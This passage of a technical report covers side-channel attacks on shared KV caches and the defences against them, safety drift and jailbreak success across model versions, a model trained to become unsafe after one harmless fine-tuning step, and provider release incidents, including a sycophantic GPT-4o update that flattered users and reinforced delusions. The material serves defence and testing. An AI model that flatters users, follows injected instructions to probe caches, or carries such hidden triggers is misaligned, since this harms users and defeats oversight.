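| ShareGPT conversations | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Multi-turn chats | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixed task prompts | 0% | 63.1% |

In their tests, separate caches raised time to first token by 2 to 9 percent for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and by 8 to 39 percent for a 70-billion-parameter one.

Separate caches also reduce the number of requests a server can handle. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, derive the ratio

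capacity with sharing / capacity with separate caches = 1 + h × p / w

Here w is the average GPU time per request with sharing, p is the time to recompute a shared prefix, and h is the fraction of requests that would have to recompute it without sharing. If requests take 200 milliseconds on average with sharing, and half of them would otherwise spend 68 milliseconds recomputing a prefix, sharing gives 17 percent more capacity. In a test with Llama-3-8B, sharing gave about 60 percent more capacity.

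### Sharing only text judged harmless

Chu and colleagues built SafeKV, which treats every new cache block as private until a background check clears it. The check first applies fixed rules to detect patterns such as email addresses and identity numbers. A small language model then checks for private details that have no fixed format, and a large one evaluates the uncertain cases in context. SafeKV also monitors who reuses each shared block and makes the block private again if the pattern of reuse resembles probing. Chu and colleagues report up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches.

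Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, tested their own reconstruction of SafeKV because SafeKV's code isn't public. The reconstruction protected 97 percent of prompts that contained private information, but it missed indirect clues, such as a user working in "the only bakery in the city". When the small language model ran on the same GPU as the main model, its check took 2.6 seconds on average, and other customers couldn't reuse the text until it finished. The check caused much less delay when the small model had its own GPU.

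A public text can still reveal something private about the person who used it, because the choice of text can depend on a private question. Sun and Xiao demonstrated this with an assistant that answered questions by looking up passages from Wikipedia. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question and tried to tell which of four passages the assistant had retrieved first. The attacker was right in 85 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

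### Cutting off suspicious reuse

CacheSolidarity records which account created each cache entry and acts when a second account reuses it, regardless of what the text says. Suppose Anna's prompt consists of a common template followed by her medical details, and Ben uses the same template with his own details. The system lets him reuse the template and flags the entry where their prompts diverge. If Carla then sends the template followed by a guess at Anna's details, she can reuse the template, but the engine recomputes everything after it whether or not her guess is right.

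This leaves two gaps. Nothing protects the first block of a prompt, and if Carla arrives before Ben, her first correct guess is an ordinary hit. In four datasets of real prompts, 0.01 to 1.35 percent of the prompts containing private information had it in the first block. A language model guessed the information on the first try in 1.5 to 5 percent of prompts.

CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70 percent more reuse and 30 percent lower latency than separate caches. The gains were largest when customers shared long prefixes. When they repeated only their own prompts, all the systems performed about equally well. Averaged over five workloads, its performance was within 5 to 10 percent of that of an unprotected shared cache.

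Pennas and colleagues also measured how the strength of the timing signal varies:

- A longer shared prefix widens the gap between hits and misses, because a miss then requires more work.
- A larger model widens it for the same reason. With a model of half a billion parameters, hits and misses looked almost the same.
- A busier server hides the gap, because waiting times come to vary by more than a hit saves.
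- A faster GPU narrows it. The signal was weaker on an H100 than on an A100.

CacheSolidarity uses these measurements to turn off its protection when the timings of cache hits and misses overlap too much to tell apart. This is sensible if attackers can time only their own probe.

### Hiding the speed of a hit

Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, lets customers share even sensitive text. It relies on an attacker having to try many continuations of the same prefix to recover unknown text. If the secret contains H bits of information and each probe reveals at most C bits, recovering it takes at least H / C probes. Eight words, each chosen from four options, contain 16 bits, so an attacker who learns only "hit" or "miss" from each probe needs at least 16.

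For each account and sensitive prefix, Mirage keeps a score that rises by one for every new continuation and decays by half a percent per second. The first continuation passes at normal speed. A second one soon afterwards raises the score above the limit of one, and Mirage starts delaying responses under that prefix. A score of two takes about 138 seconds to fall back to the limit.

A delayed response leaves the gateway at

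release time = max(actual time, a high estimate of the time for a miss)

The estimate is based on the slowest 3 percent of recent misses, with a margin added. Mirage delays every token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would make the next few arrive in a burst. The GPU can serve other requests during the delay.

Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against three published attacks on SGLang. On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the attack by Song and colleagues recovered 92.4 percent of its targets without protection and 0.2 percent with Mirage. The recovery rates of the other two attacks fell from 59.4 to 0.4 percent and from 68.8 percent to zero. With Mirage on Llama-3-8B, a customer's first request took 150 milliseconds, almost the same as without protection, and a request during an attack took 418 milliseconds.

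These tests ran one request at a time, which makes timing differences easiest to see. Another check with up to 16 requests at once also found almost no signal in the responses to the attacker's probes.

Delaying cache hits still leaves a small leak. Yan and Zhang trained a classifier to tell delayed hits from misses, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They convert this to at most 0.06 bits per probe, or about 17 probes for each bit of the secret. But a classifier that used only the time gaps between tokens scored 0.63 on the DeepSeek model. The same rough conversion gives 0.26 bits per probe, or about four probes per bit.

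Each authenticated account also has its own score and can make one guess without delay, so an attacker with 50 accounts could test 50 diagnoses this way. A single score for all accounts would prevent this, but in one test it delayed 93 percent of legitimate requests.

### Where the saved time goes

In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao point out that a cache hit also speeds up the requests waiting behind it. Suppose the engine can process four units of work per step. The attacker sends a probe with a four-unit prefix and one unit of new text, followed by requests A, B and C, which need three, four and four units.

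| Step | If the prefix is cached | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probe's new text (1), A (3) | Probe's prefix (4) |
| 2 | B (4) | Probe's new text (1), A (3) |
| 3 | C (4) | B (4) |
| 4 | Free | C (4) |

The hit saves one step of work, so every waiting request (A, B and C) finishes a full step earlier. Even if the provider delays the response to the probe, the attacker can still see when A, B and C finish. None of the three contains the text in question, so a defence that looks for repeated or suspicious text would not delay them.

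Sun and Xiao measured this on an idle vLLM server with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one L40S GPU. A cache hit of 1,024 tokens made each of 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. A smaller hit can have a larger effect if the waiting requests exactly fill their steps, because one extra block then pushes part of every request into the next step. A hit of 16 tokens made seven of eight waiting requests finish about 160 milliseconds earlier.

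They scored the attack by its advantage, the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of giving that answer when it isn't. An attacker who guesses scores zero, and one who is always right scores one. To imitate other customers, they replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure service at up to half the server's capacity. A single probe detected texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98. A first version had done worse on 256-token texts, so they corrected its design, ran it again, and then repeated that run with all settings fixed.

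The probe's own response was a poor signal under the same load. For a 1,024-token text at a quarter to half of capacity, it gave an advantage between -0.03 and 0.19. This agrees with Pennas and colleagues' finding that load hides the gap, but CacheSolidarity could therefore switch off its protection while the requests behind the probe still reveal the cache hit.

One reading takes 20 to 176 requests and about 17,000 to 22,000 input tokens, which would cost 14 to 18 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's input price. An attacker who tries many texts may still get mostly false positives if few of the texts are cached. If one text in 1,000 is cached, Sun and Xiao can guarantee only that at least 14 percent of positive answers are right.

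They then tested how well existing defences hold up:

- Hiding the probe's own timing perfectly left an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on both vLLM and SGLang.
- CacheSolidarity, with its protection always on, left an advantage of about 0.98 for the first hit by another account. Its flags also revealed whether the victim had sent a text, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.
- Random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, proposed in *Governing the KV Cache*, left about 0.99 on an idle server for texts of 1,024 tokens or more.

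Random delays work poorly because the attacker can compare many waiting requests. If k requests finish just before the probe and k just after it, the hit shifts the second group by s seconds, and each response gets an independent, exponentially distributed delay with mean μ, the attacker can reach an advantage of at least

1 − e^(−k × s / (2 × μ))

With eight requests on each side, keeping this below 0.1 requires an average delay of about 38 times the shift, or 2.6 seconds for a shift of 69 milliseconds. In Sun and Xiao's experiments, delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the size of the shift, reduced it to 0.1 for an attacker who only averaged the response times.

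### When the reading fails

| Server | Text length in tokens | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One L40S, up to half of capacity | 256 to 4,096 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| One L40S, three quarters of capacity | 256 to 4,096 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| Four L40S, requests sent to the copy with the longest match | 1,024 | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Four L40S, requests sent to each copy in turn, one probe | 1,024 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Two RTX PRO 6000, requests sent to the copy with the longest match | 1,024 | 0.14 to 0.45 |

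On a busy server, the attacker's main problem is that other requests push the victim's text out of the cache. Above 90 percent of capacity, the attacker's own requests help overload the engine. Another customer's request can also arrive during the reading and upset the count of steps. On one L40S, the attacker has an 80 percent chance of avoiding this only if other customers send fewer than about ten requests per second. In practice, most such interruptions did not spoil the reading.

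Processing more tokens per step makes short texts harder to detect. The RTX PRO 6000 cards processed up to 8,192 tokens per step, four times as many as the L40S, but texts of 4,096 tokens or more were still detectable on them. Sending requests to each copy in turn hides a hit from a single probe, but makes an honest customer equally unlikely to benefit from the cache.

The method shows whether someone recently sent a known text. It doesn't recover unknown text, and Sun and Xiao didn't try it on a commercial service.

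### How much benefit can be shared?

Sun and Xiao also prove a limit that applies to any defence. If the attacker's advantage is at most ε for each text, the benefit that a customer gets from text written by k other accounts is at most

R × k × ε

R is the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. If the outcome is the average response time, limited by a two-second timeout, R is two seconds. With k = 3 and ε = 0.01, sharing can then save the customer at most 0.06 seconds on average, whereas reusing 4,096 tokens on the L40S would save about 0.3 seconds.

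The proof considers the k other accounts that hold the shared text and replaces it with random text, one account at a time. By assumption, each replacement changes what the customer can observe by at most ε. After k replacements, nobody else has the text, so the customer can no longer benefit from sharing. The customer's original benefit is therefore limited to the total effect of those k changes. If ε is zero, the customer gains nothing and only the provider saves work.

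The limit no longer rules out any benefit once k reaches 1/ε, so a provider could in principle share very popular text, used by thousands of accounts, while leaking very little about each one. Sun and Xiao considered a scheme that starts sharing a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it. But an attacker with enough accounts can send the text until the sharing starts, then watch for the victim's next request.

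The proof doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which each token uses only part of the network, because the duration of a step in these models depends on the text. The attack still worked on one such model. The proof also assumes that the customer who benefits stays within the same rate limits as the attacker. It isn't known whether a provider could give the savings only to larger customers without the others noticing. The proof also requires that the victim's response lengths and the timing of later requests not depend on the content of the text or the responses, since that could reveal the text even with separate caches.

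### Keeping the savings on a large service

The queue is useful to an attacker only if one customer's work visibly delays another's. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) tested this on one small model from each of the commercial APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test sent either a very long prompt or one of 64 tokens, and checked whether the response times of other short requests sent around the same time revealed which it was. The prompt's own response time distinguished the two with an advantage of 0.79 to 0.997. The estimated advantages from the other requests were all close to zero, and the highest upper bound was 0.037. A large service probably spreads requests over so many GPUs that one prompt makes no visible difference, but the test covered only a few models and routes.

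On such a service, delaying only cache hits may be enough. Isonomy, the system described in the paper, isolates every request by default but keeps one cache for all accounts. When a request hits the cache, Isonomy estimates which server would have handled a miss and when the response would have been ready, then holds the response until about that time. The server matters because many clusters send a request to the machine that already has its prefix, and that machine's queue may be shorter or longer than the queue at the server that would have handled a miss.

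On up to eight L40S GPUs, timing a probe gave an attacker an advantage of at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. In a test on two GPUs at full load, the version that predicts these times kept 98 percent of an unprotected cache's throughput. Separate caches for each account kept 95 percent when customers mostly reused their own text, and 80 percent when they shared more documents. Isonomy delayed cache hits by about a third of a second on average in one workload.

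This is compatible with the limit. The saved GPU time shortens everyone's wait a little, and the savings from thousands of accounts can add up to a large benefit even if nobody can detect any one account's contribution. But a customer whose request hits the cache gets neither an early response nor a discount for cached tokens, since either would reveal the hit. Isonomy's protection may not be enough for a small company that runs one or two GPUs, because it can't assume that its queue hides individual hits.

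### Does Mirage survive the objection?

Mirage's proof covers the response to the attacker's probe, and the argument about queues doesn't contradict it. But Mirage leaves the engine's schedule unchanged, so a hit still lets the requests behind it finish early. If those requests contain fresh text, Mirage doesn't delay them. It also doesn't slow the first guess, and one guess is enough to confirm a known text. Mirage therefore doesn't offer the same protection as separate caches, although Yan and Zhang describe its security as comparable for the attacks they tested.

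Nobody appears to have tested the queue attack on Mirage. Mirage wasn't among the defences Sun and Xiao examined, and Yan and Zhang measured only the responses to an attacker's probes. The result for perfectly hidden probes suggests the attack would work on a small server. But Sun and Xiao assumed the engine serves requests in order of arrival, while the engine in Yan and Zhang's main tests served requests with the longest cached match first, so the attack might need changes.

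### Where to draw the boundaries

For now, a provider that promises privacy between customers should give each customer a separate cache. A provider that wants to share a cache across accounts should first test whether customers can detect one another's load, and should tell them what the cache may reveal.

A provider can tell accounts apart but not the users behind them, so a relay, or a clinic that uses one account for all its patients, has to tell the provider which users' requests to keep separate. The *Isonomy* paper notes that vLLM, SGLang and Fireworks let a client restrict cache reuse, down to a single request. If a provider has no such setting, the relay needs separate accounts or workspaces that don't share a cache. A relay that adds its own cache must also separate users there. Sun and Xiao cite a case in which a shared storage layer dropped the salt from its keys, which made cache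 hits detectable again.

An application may need to divide its cache even if all its users trust one another. An agent that reads a malicious web page could follow hidden instructions to probe the cache for other users' texts and send the results to the attacker. Giving each conversation its own salt prevents this and can preserve most of the savings. In the workload where customers mostly reused their own text, 89 percent of the reusable tokens came from earlier in the same conversation. The main loss is that the server has to process the application's standard instructions again for each new conversation.

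## What happens to security when the model behind a name is updated?

A security test covers a service only as it was configured at the time. If the provider later changes the weights, system prompt, filters or anything else that shapes the responses, the model may refuse or reveal different things, and the test results may no longer apply.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured how much the configuration matters by running 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half on ChatGPT's website and half through the API names that OpenAI offers for testing the website's models. Another model played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific ideas. GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API, and it flattered the user, reinforced delusions or otherwise behaved harmfully about half as much. For GPT-5 the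 gap was smaller and in the opposite direction.

They also compared their API results from October 2025 with August results from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench. Both used the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest`. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by October the balance had reversed. The comparison is based on only 14 conversations at each date, graded by GPT-5. But GPT-4o behaved much the same at both dates, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the reversal.

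### Measuring drift

Researchers call such changes behavioural drift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave an early demonstration in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* by sending the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows some of their results. The jailbreak they used, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, was popular online at the time.

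| Test | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions answered | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Same questions, with the jailbreak | 78% to 31% | 100% to 96% |
| Code that ran without editing | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Code that ran after removing extra text | 52% to 70% | 46% to 48% |

GPT-4 became much harder to misuse, and its code improved. But the June version wrapped the code in formatting marks although it was told to write only code, so a program that ran the output directly would have failed most of the time. GPT-3.5 seemed to get worse at refusing harmful questions, but it answered only six more out of 100, which could be chance.

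Averages can hide changes in individual answers. On questions from a US medical exam, the June version of GPT-4 was only about four percentage points less accurate than the earlier version, but 12.2 percent of the answers changed. It corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A model can likewise keep the same overall failure rate on a security test while failing on different prompts.

A model can answer the same question differently without being updated, because it chooses tokens partly at random. Between March and June, GPT-3.5 changed 27 percent of its answers to an opinion survey. When Chen and colleagues asked the same version twice, only 2.8 percent of answers differed for March and 7 percent for June, so most of the 27 percent was real drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that neither this study nor later ones, including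 that of Kirgis and colleagues, state how small a change they could have detected. Before comparing two versions, a customer should run the old one twice, since a difference no larger than the gap between those runs is not evidence of drift.

### Newer versions are not always safer

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four model families with the same 726 hostile prompts, half of which included images. The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced harmful content.

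| Older and newer model | All prompts | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 9% to 27% | 30% to 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% to 19% | 5% to 19% | 12% to 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% | 61% to 50% | 63% to 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% | 47% to 35% | 31% to 33% |

Ford and colleagues report the overall changes as +8%, +10%, −7% and −5%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the rate rose by about 40 percent for GPT and doubled for Claude. A company that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and tested only text would have seen a slight improvement, even though attacks with images now succeeded three times as often.

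The newer GPT and Claude models refused fewer requests, which probably explains part of the increase. A model that answers more questions is more useful, but it also has more chances to give a harmful answer.

The size of these changes is uncertain. Seventeen people rated the older models' responses and 12 rated the newer ones', and the two groups may have judged harm differently. GPT-5 still came out as more harmful than GPT-4o on prompts with images after a statistical adjustment for strict and lenient raters, though the calculation didn't fully converge. The paper also gives much lower success rates for the older GPT and Claude models in its main text than in its results table. If the lower rates are correct, the increases were larger.

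Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested whether attacks on an old version of a model still work on a new one, using four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. Mitra used an automated search to create a separate set of attacks for each generation, then replayed each set against the other three. An attack counted as successful if a small language model judged the response to be harmful and not a refusal.

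| Successful attempts | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks written for that generation | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Of these, attacks about cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Of these, attacks about misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Plain harmful requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Replayed attacks succeeded in only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of attempts. Against Gemma 3, the most vulnerable generation, they succeeded in 4.5 to 6.7 percent, while attacks written for it succeeded in 33.7 percent. A company that tested Gemma 3 only with attacks collected from earlier versions would have greatly underestimated the risk.

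The last row of the table suggests that fixed benchmarks can catch at least part of this pattern, although Mitra concludes that they would miss it entirely. The plain requests were a fixed list of 400, and their success rate doubled in Gemma 3. A tester can use such a list to notice that something has changed, but needs new attacks to find out how bad the change is.

Mitra ran only three searches per generation and doesn't claim statistical significance, although every search on Gemma 3 found more successful attacks than any search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. A larger model confirmed 34 of 46 responses that the small judge model had labelled harmful. These figures come from the November 2026 version of the paper. The original version counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, which overstated how often attacks carried over by a factor of 6 to 16.

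### Can testing before an update predict what happens after it?

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give identical answers to every prompt and still behave differently after the same harmless update. This is possible because the effect of training depends on a model's weights, and different weights can produce the same answers.

Consider a toy model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. The output equals the input if both weights are 1, and also if a is 10 and b is 0.1. One step of training changes each weight in proportion to the other:

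new a = a − s × b

new b = b − s × a

Here s combines the size of the training step with the model's error. If s is 0.001, the model with equal weights multiplies its input by 0.998 after the update. The model with unequal weights multiplies it by 0.900, so the same update changes it about 50 times as much. A large network has many such combinations of weights. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose the weights so that a particular harmful response appears only after the update.

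They tested the idea by training a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama to behave safely until it received one more training step, on 32 ordinary instructions, and unsafely after that. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that step reduced the altered model's rate of safe responses from 95.4 to 8.5 percent. The original model's rate barely changed, from 97.5 to 97.3 percent.

This experiment is highly artificial, because the researchers trained the model to fail and prepared it for a particular kind of update. When they used mathematics problems for the training step instead, the altered model still responded safely 92.3 percent of the time. The method also failed when they made the training step a tenth of the size. Bakman and colleagues don't claim ordinary training produces such models. But their proof means a customer who fine-tunes a model has to test the result, even if the original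 passed every test, and especially if someone may have tampered with the original.

### Three releases that went wrong

Providers have published detailed accounts of several faulty releases. None of the three accounts described here reports a security breach, but a release process that misses a drop in quality can miss a drop in security in the same way.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which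 had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. Measuring whether users like the answers is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because users may like sycophantic answers.

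By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a release over behavioural problems even if the measurements look good.

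Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 came from the serving infrastructure, not from a new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs:

- From 5 August, the service sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. After a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, it affected 16 percent in the worst hour.
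- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- Code deployed around the same time exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

Pinning a snapshot didn't protect customers from these bugs, because the weights hadn't changed. Their exposure depended more on which platform they used. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two bugs didn't affect outside platforms.

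Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, and releases changes to a small group first. These checks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could succeed one time and fail the next. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

A test can easily miss such a fault. If the fault affected 0.8 percent of requests, only about 16 of 2,000 test prompts would reach the wrong servers. If misrouting made a failure 10 percentage points more likely, it would add only one or two failures. The service also tended to keep sending a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so a few users had many bad responses and most had none. Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on its production systems.

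In March and April 2026, changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made it worse while the models behind it stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Faster but less capable responses |
| Clearing old reasoning after an hour's pause | 26 March | 10 April | A bug kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had done things |
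| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 April | 20 April | A 3 percent drop on one coding evaluation |

The API was unaffected, so a developer who tested the same models through it would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. The instruction to write shorter messages had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found its effect only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests. The company now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and adds a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that could make the agent less capable.

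### Pin a snapshot or follow the alias?

Pinning means requesting a fixed snapshot of a model instead of an alias. It lets customers repeat tests, compare results over time and choose when to switch versions. Customers who use an alias get improvements automatically, but the provider decides when the model changes and may change it before they can test the new version.

The evidence doesn't show whether pinning a model version or updating it is more secure in general. A customer who stayed on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 kept a model that answered 78 percent of harmful questions under a popular jailbreak, compared with 31 percent for the June version. But a customer who stayed on GPT-4o when GPT-5 appeared avoided the increase in successful image-based attacks that Ford and colleagues measured. A jailbreak that works on a pinned model today will probably still work next month. Mitra's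 results suggest that a new version stops most existing attacks, though attackers can then look for new ones.

Pinning is also temporary, because providers retire old models.

| Provider | Names that can move | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Short names of models before Claude 4.6 | At least 60 days for public models |
| OpenAI | Some, including `chat-latest` | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews |
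| Google | Auto-updated aliases, which follow the latest stable Gemini model | About two months for several image models in 2026 |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists earliest retirement dates that are generally a year after release. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a snapshot dated 29 September 2025, lasted 14 months. Anthropic announced its retirement on 30 September 2026 and ended access on 30 November. Requests to a retired model fail. Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude have their own retirement dates, so a model can become unavailable on one platform before another.

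OpenAI has scheduled both the dated GPT-5 snapshot and the plain name `gpt-5` to shut down on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down in January 2027 after only three months' notice, although neither looks like a specialised variant or a preview. OpenAI's policy also allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

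In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that its aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. Anthropic's newer models don't have such aliases, but Google still offers them.

A model can become harder to test even while it remains available. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, so new customers couldn't repeat older tests. Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls randomness, from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Testers who used to set it to zero for steadier answers must now run each test more times.

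Pinning is usually the better choice for an application that handles private data or can take actions, as long as the customer tests each new version when it appears instead of waiting for a retirement notice. Sixty days is little time if the replacement turns out to fail a security test. An alias suits a low-risk internal tool that nobody has time to maintain better. The service can still change without notice under a pinned name, and detecting those changes takes separate methods.

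### How many prompts does a comparison need?

Suppose the old version fails 1 percent of security prompts and a customer wants to know if the new one fails 2 percent. With failure rates p for the old version and q for the new, the number of different prompts needed for each version is about

n = (u + v)² × [p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The value of u sets the risk of a false alarm, and v sets the chance of detecting a real increase. For a 5 percent risk and an 80 percent chance, u is 1.645 and v is 0.842. The calculation is then

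n = 6.185 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 1,825

Testing both versions therefore takes about 3,650 responses. A stricter test, with a 1 percent risk of a false alarm and a 95 percent chance of detection, needs about 4,650 prompts for each version. A test with 100 prompts is nearly useless for this purpose, because a model that fails 2 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of passing all of them.

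Sending the same prompts to both versions can reduce the number of prompts needed, because the tester can focus on those where the results differ. In the best case, the new version fails wherever the old one did and also on another 1 percent of prompts. Five new failures and no improvements would be enough evidence that the new version is worse, since all five differences would go that way by chance only one time in 32. About 670 prompts give an 80 percent chance of finding five. Real comparisons need more prompts because responses vary randomly.

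At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 3,650 requests with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens each cost only about $100, but judging the responses accurately is harder. If an automated judge catches every failure but also wrongly flags 2 percent of safe responses, each version needs about 4,300 prompts instead of 1,825. The prompts also have to differ in substance, since 1,825 rewordings of 50 requests provide much less information than 1,825 separate requests.

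An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even when the model's failure rate is low. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. At 2 percent, the chance is 87 percent. For serious failures, such as revealing another user's data, the application therefore needs controls that work even if the model obeys the attacker.

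### Releasing a new version

Before testing, the customer should record everything that affects the response: the exact model name, the API version, the platform, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the reasoning effort and other settings, and the versions of filters and client software. If the model can search documents, the test also needs a fixed copy of them. The customer should keep these records in its own files. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its stored-prompt feature and its evaluation platform, so customers who relied on them had to move their prompts and tests elsewhere.

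The customer then runs the old version twice and the new version at least once with the same configuration. A useful test set includes plain harmful requests, known attacks, new attacks written for the new version, and ordinary requests, which show whether the model now refuses legitimate work. If users can send images, the attacks should include images. Tests of an agent should cover its actions as well as its text, for example whether it sends a file to an address it found on a web page. After testing through the API, the customer should test the finished product, since the Claude Code problems appeared only in the product.

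If the new version passes, the customer can release it to a small share of traffic, often called a canary release. It's best to keep each conversation on one version, because if it switches halfway through, the new model continues from the old one's answers, making it hard to tell which version caused a failure. A canary release can't replace security tests, because few ordinary users attack the system.

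The team should set rollback triggers before the release and make them numerical where possible. Suppose the old version fails 1 percent of the time, 1 percent of a service's 100,000 daily requests go to the new version, and reviewers can check 800 of its responses within a day. A rule that rolls back the release after 13 or more failures would raise a false alarm about 6 percent of the time and catch a doubling of the failure rate about 81 percent of the time. For a serious event, such as an agent using a tool without permission, one confirmed case should trigger a rollback. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o also suggests a rule that good average scores can't automatically outweigh expert testers' doubts.

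A rollback works only if the old version is still available, so the team should switch several weeks before that version retires and practise the rollback. It also has to check that the old version can read any files, tool requests or conversation records the new one has created.

Caches need separate entries for each version. The keys and values in a KV cache depend on the weights that produced them, so an operator who runs an open model must not reuse them after changing the weights. A semantic cache, which stores finished answers, may return the old model's answers under the new model's name during a test. After a rollback, it may keep returning harmful answers from the withdrawn version.

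Fine-tuned add-ons also have to be retested or replaced. For example, an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained to work with one model, may behave unpredictably with another. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the model they came from. After 6 January 2027, customers can no longer start fine-tuning jobs through its self-serve platform, so many will have to replace a fine-tuned model with detailed instructions to a newer one. If the fine-tuning had taught the model to refuse certain requests, the customer needs to check whether the instructions make the newer model refuse them as reliably.

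A small change in how a model formats its answers can break a filter that relies on them. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for yes-or-no answers in square brackets. The March version followed the requested format 99.5 percent of the time, but the June version did so only 0.5 percent of the time, mainly because it capitalised the first letter. A filter might ask a model whether a message is dangerous and block the message only if the answer is exactly "[yes]". If an update made the model answer "[Yes]" instead, the filter would let every dangerous message through, even if the model recognised them all. A safer filter blocks or holds any message for which it can't read the model's answer.

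## Can a customer tell which model is answering?

Customers who suspect that the provider has silently updated the model or substituted a cheaper one have three separate questions. Has the model behind the endpoint (the address that serves it) changed since they tested it? Does the endpoint behave like a trusted copy of the advertised model? If not, which known model does it resemble?

A method that works for one of these questions may not work for another. Monitoring an endpoint for changes can't show that it was serving the right model at the start, and a test that identifies a model despite small differences will miss a small update.

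| Method | Question | What the customer needs | Size of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of text | Has it changed? Does it match? | Text, plus earlier responses or a trusted copy's responses | About 250 responses of up to 50 tokens |
| Tracking token probabilities | Has it changed? | Token probabilities from the API | 10 to 24 one-token responses |
| Near-tied prompts | Has it changed? | Text | 15 one-token responses |
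| Fixed prompts | Has it changed? | Text | 800 responses of a few tokens |
| Ranking against a local copy | Does it match? | Text, plus the model's weights | 100 responses of up to 30 tokens |
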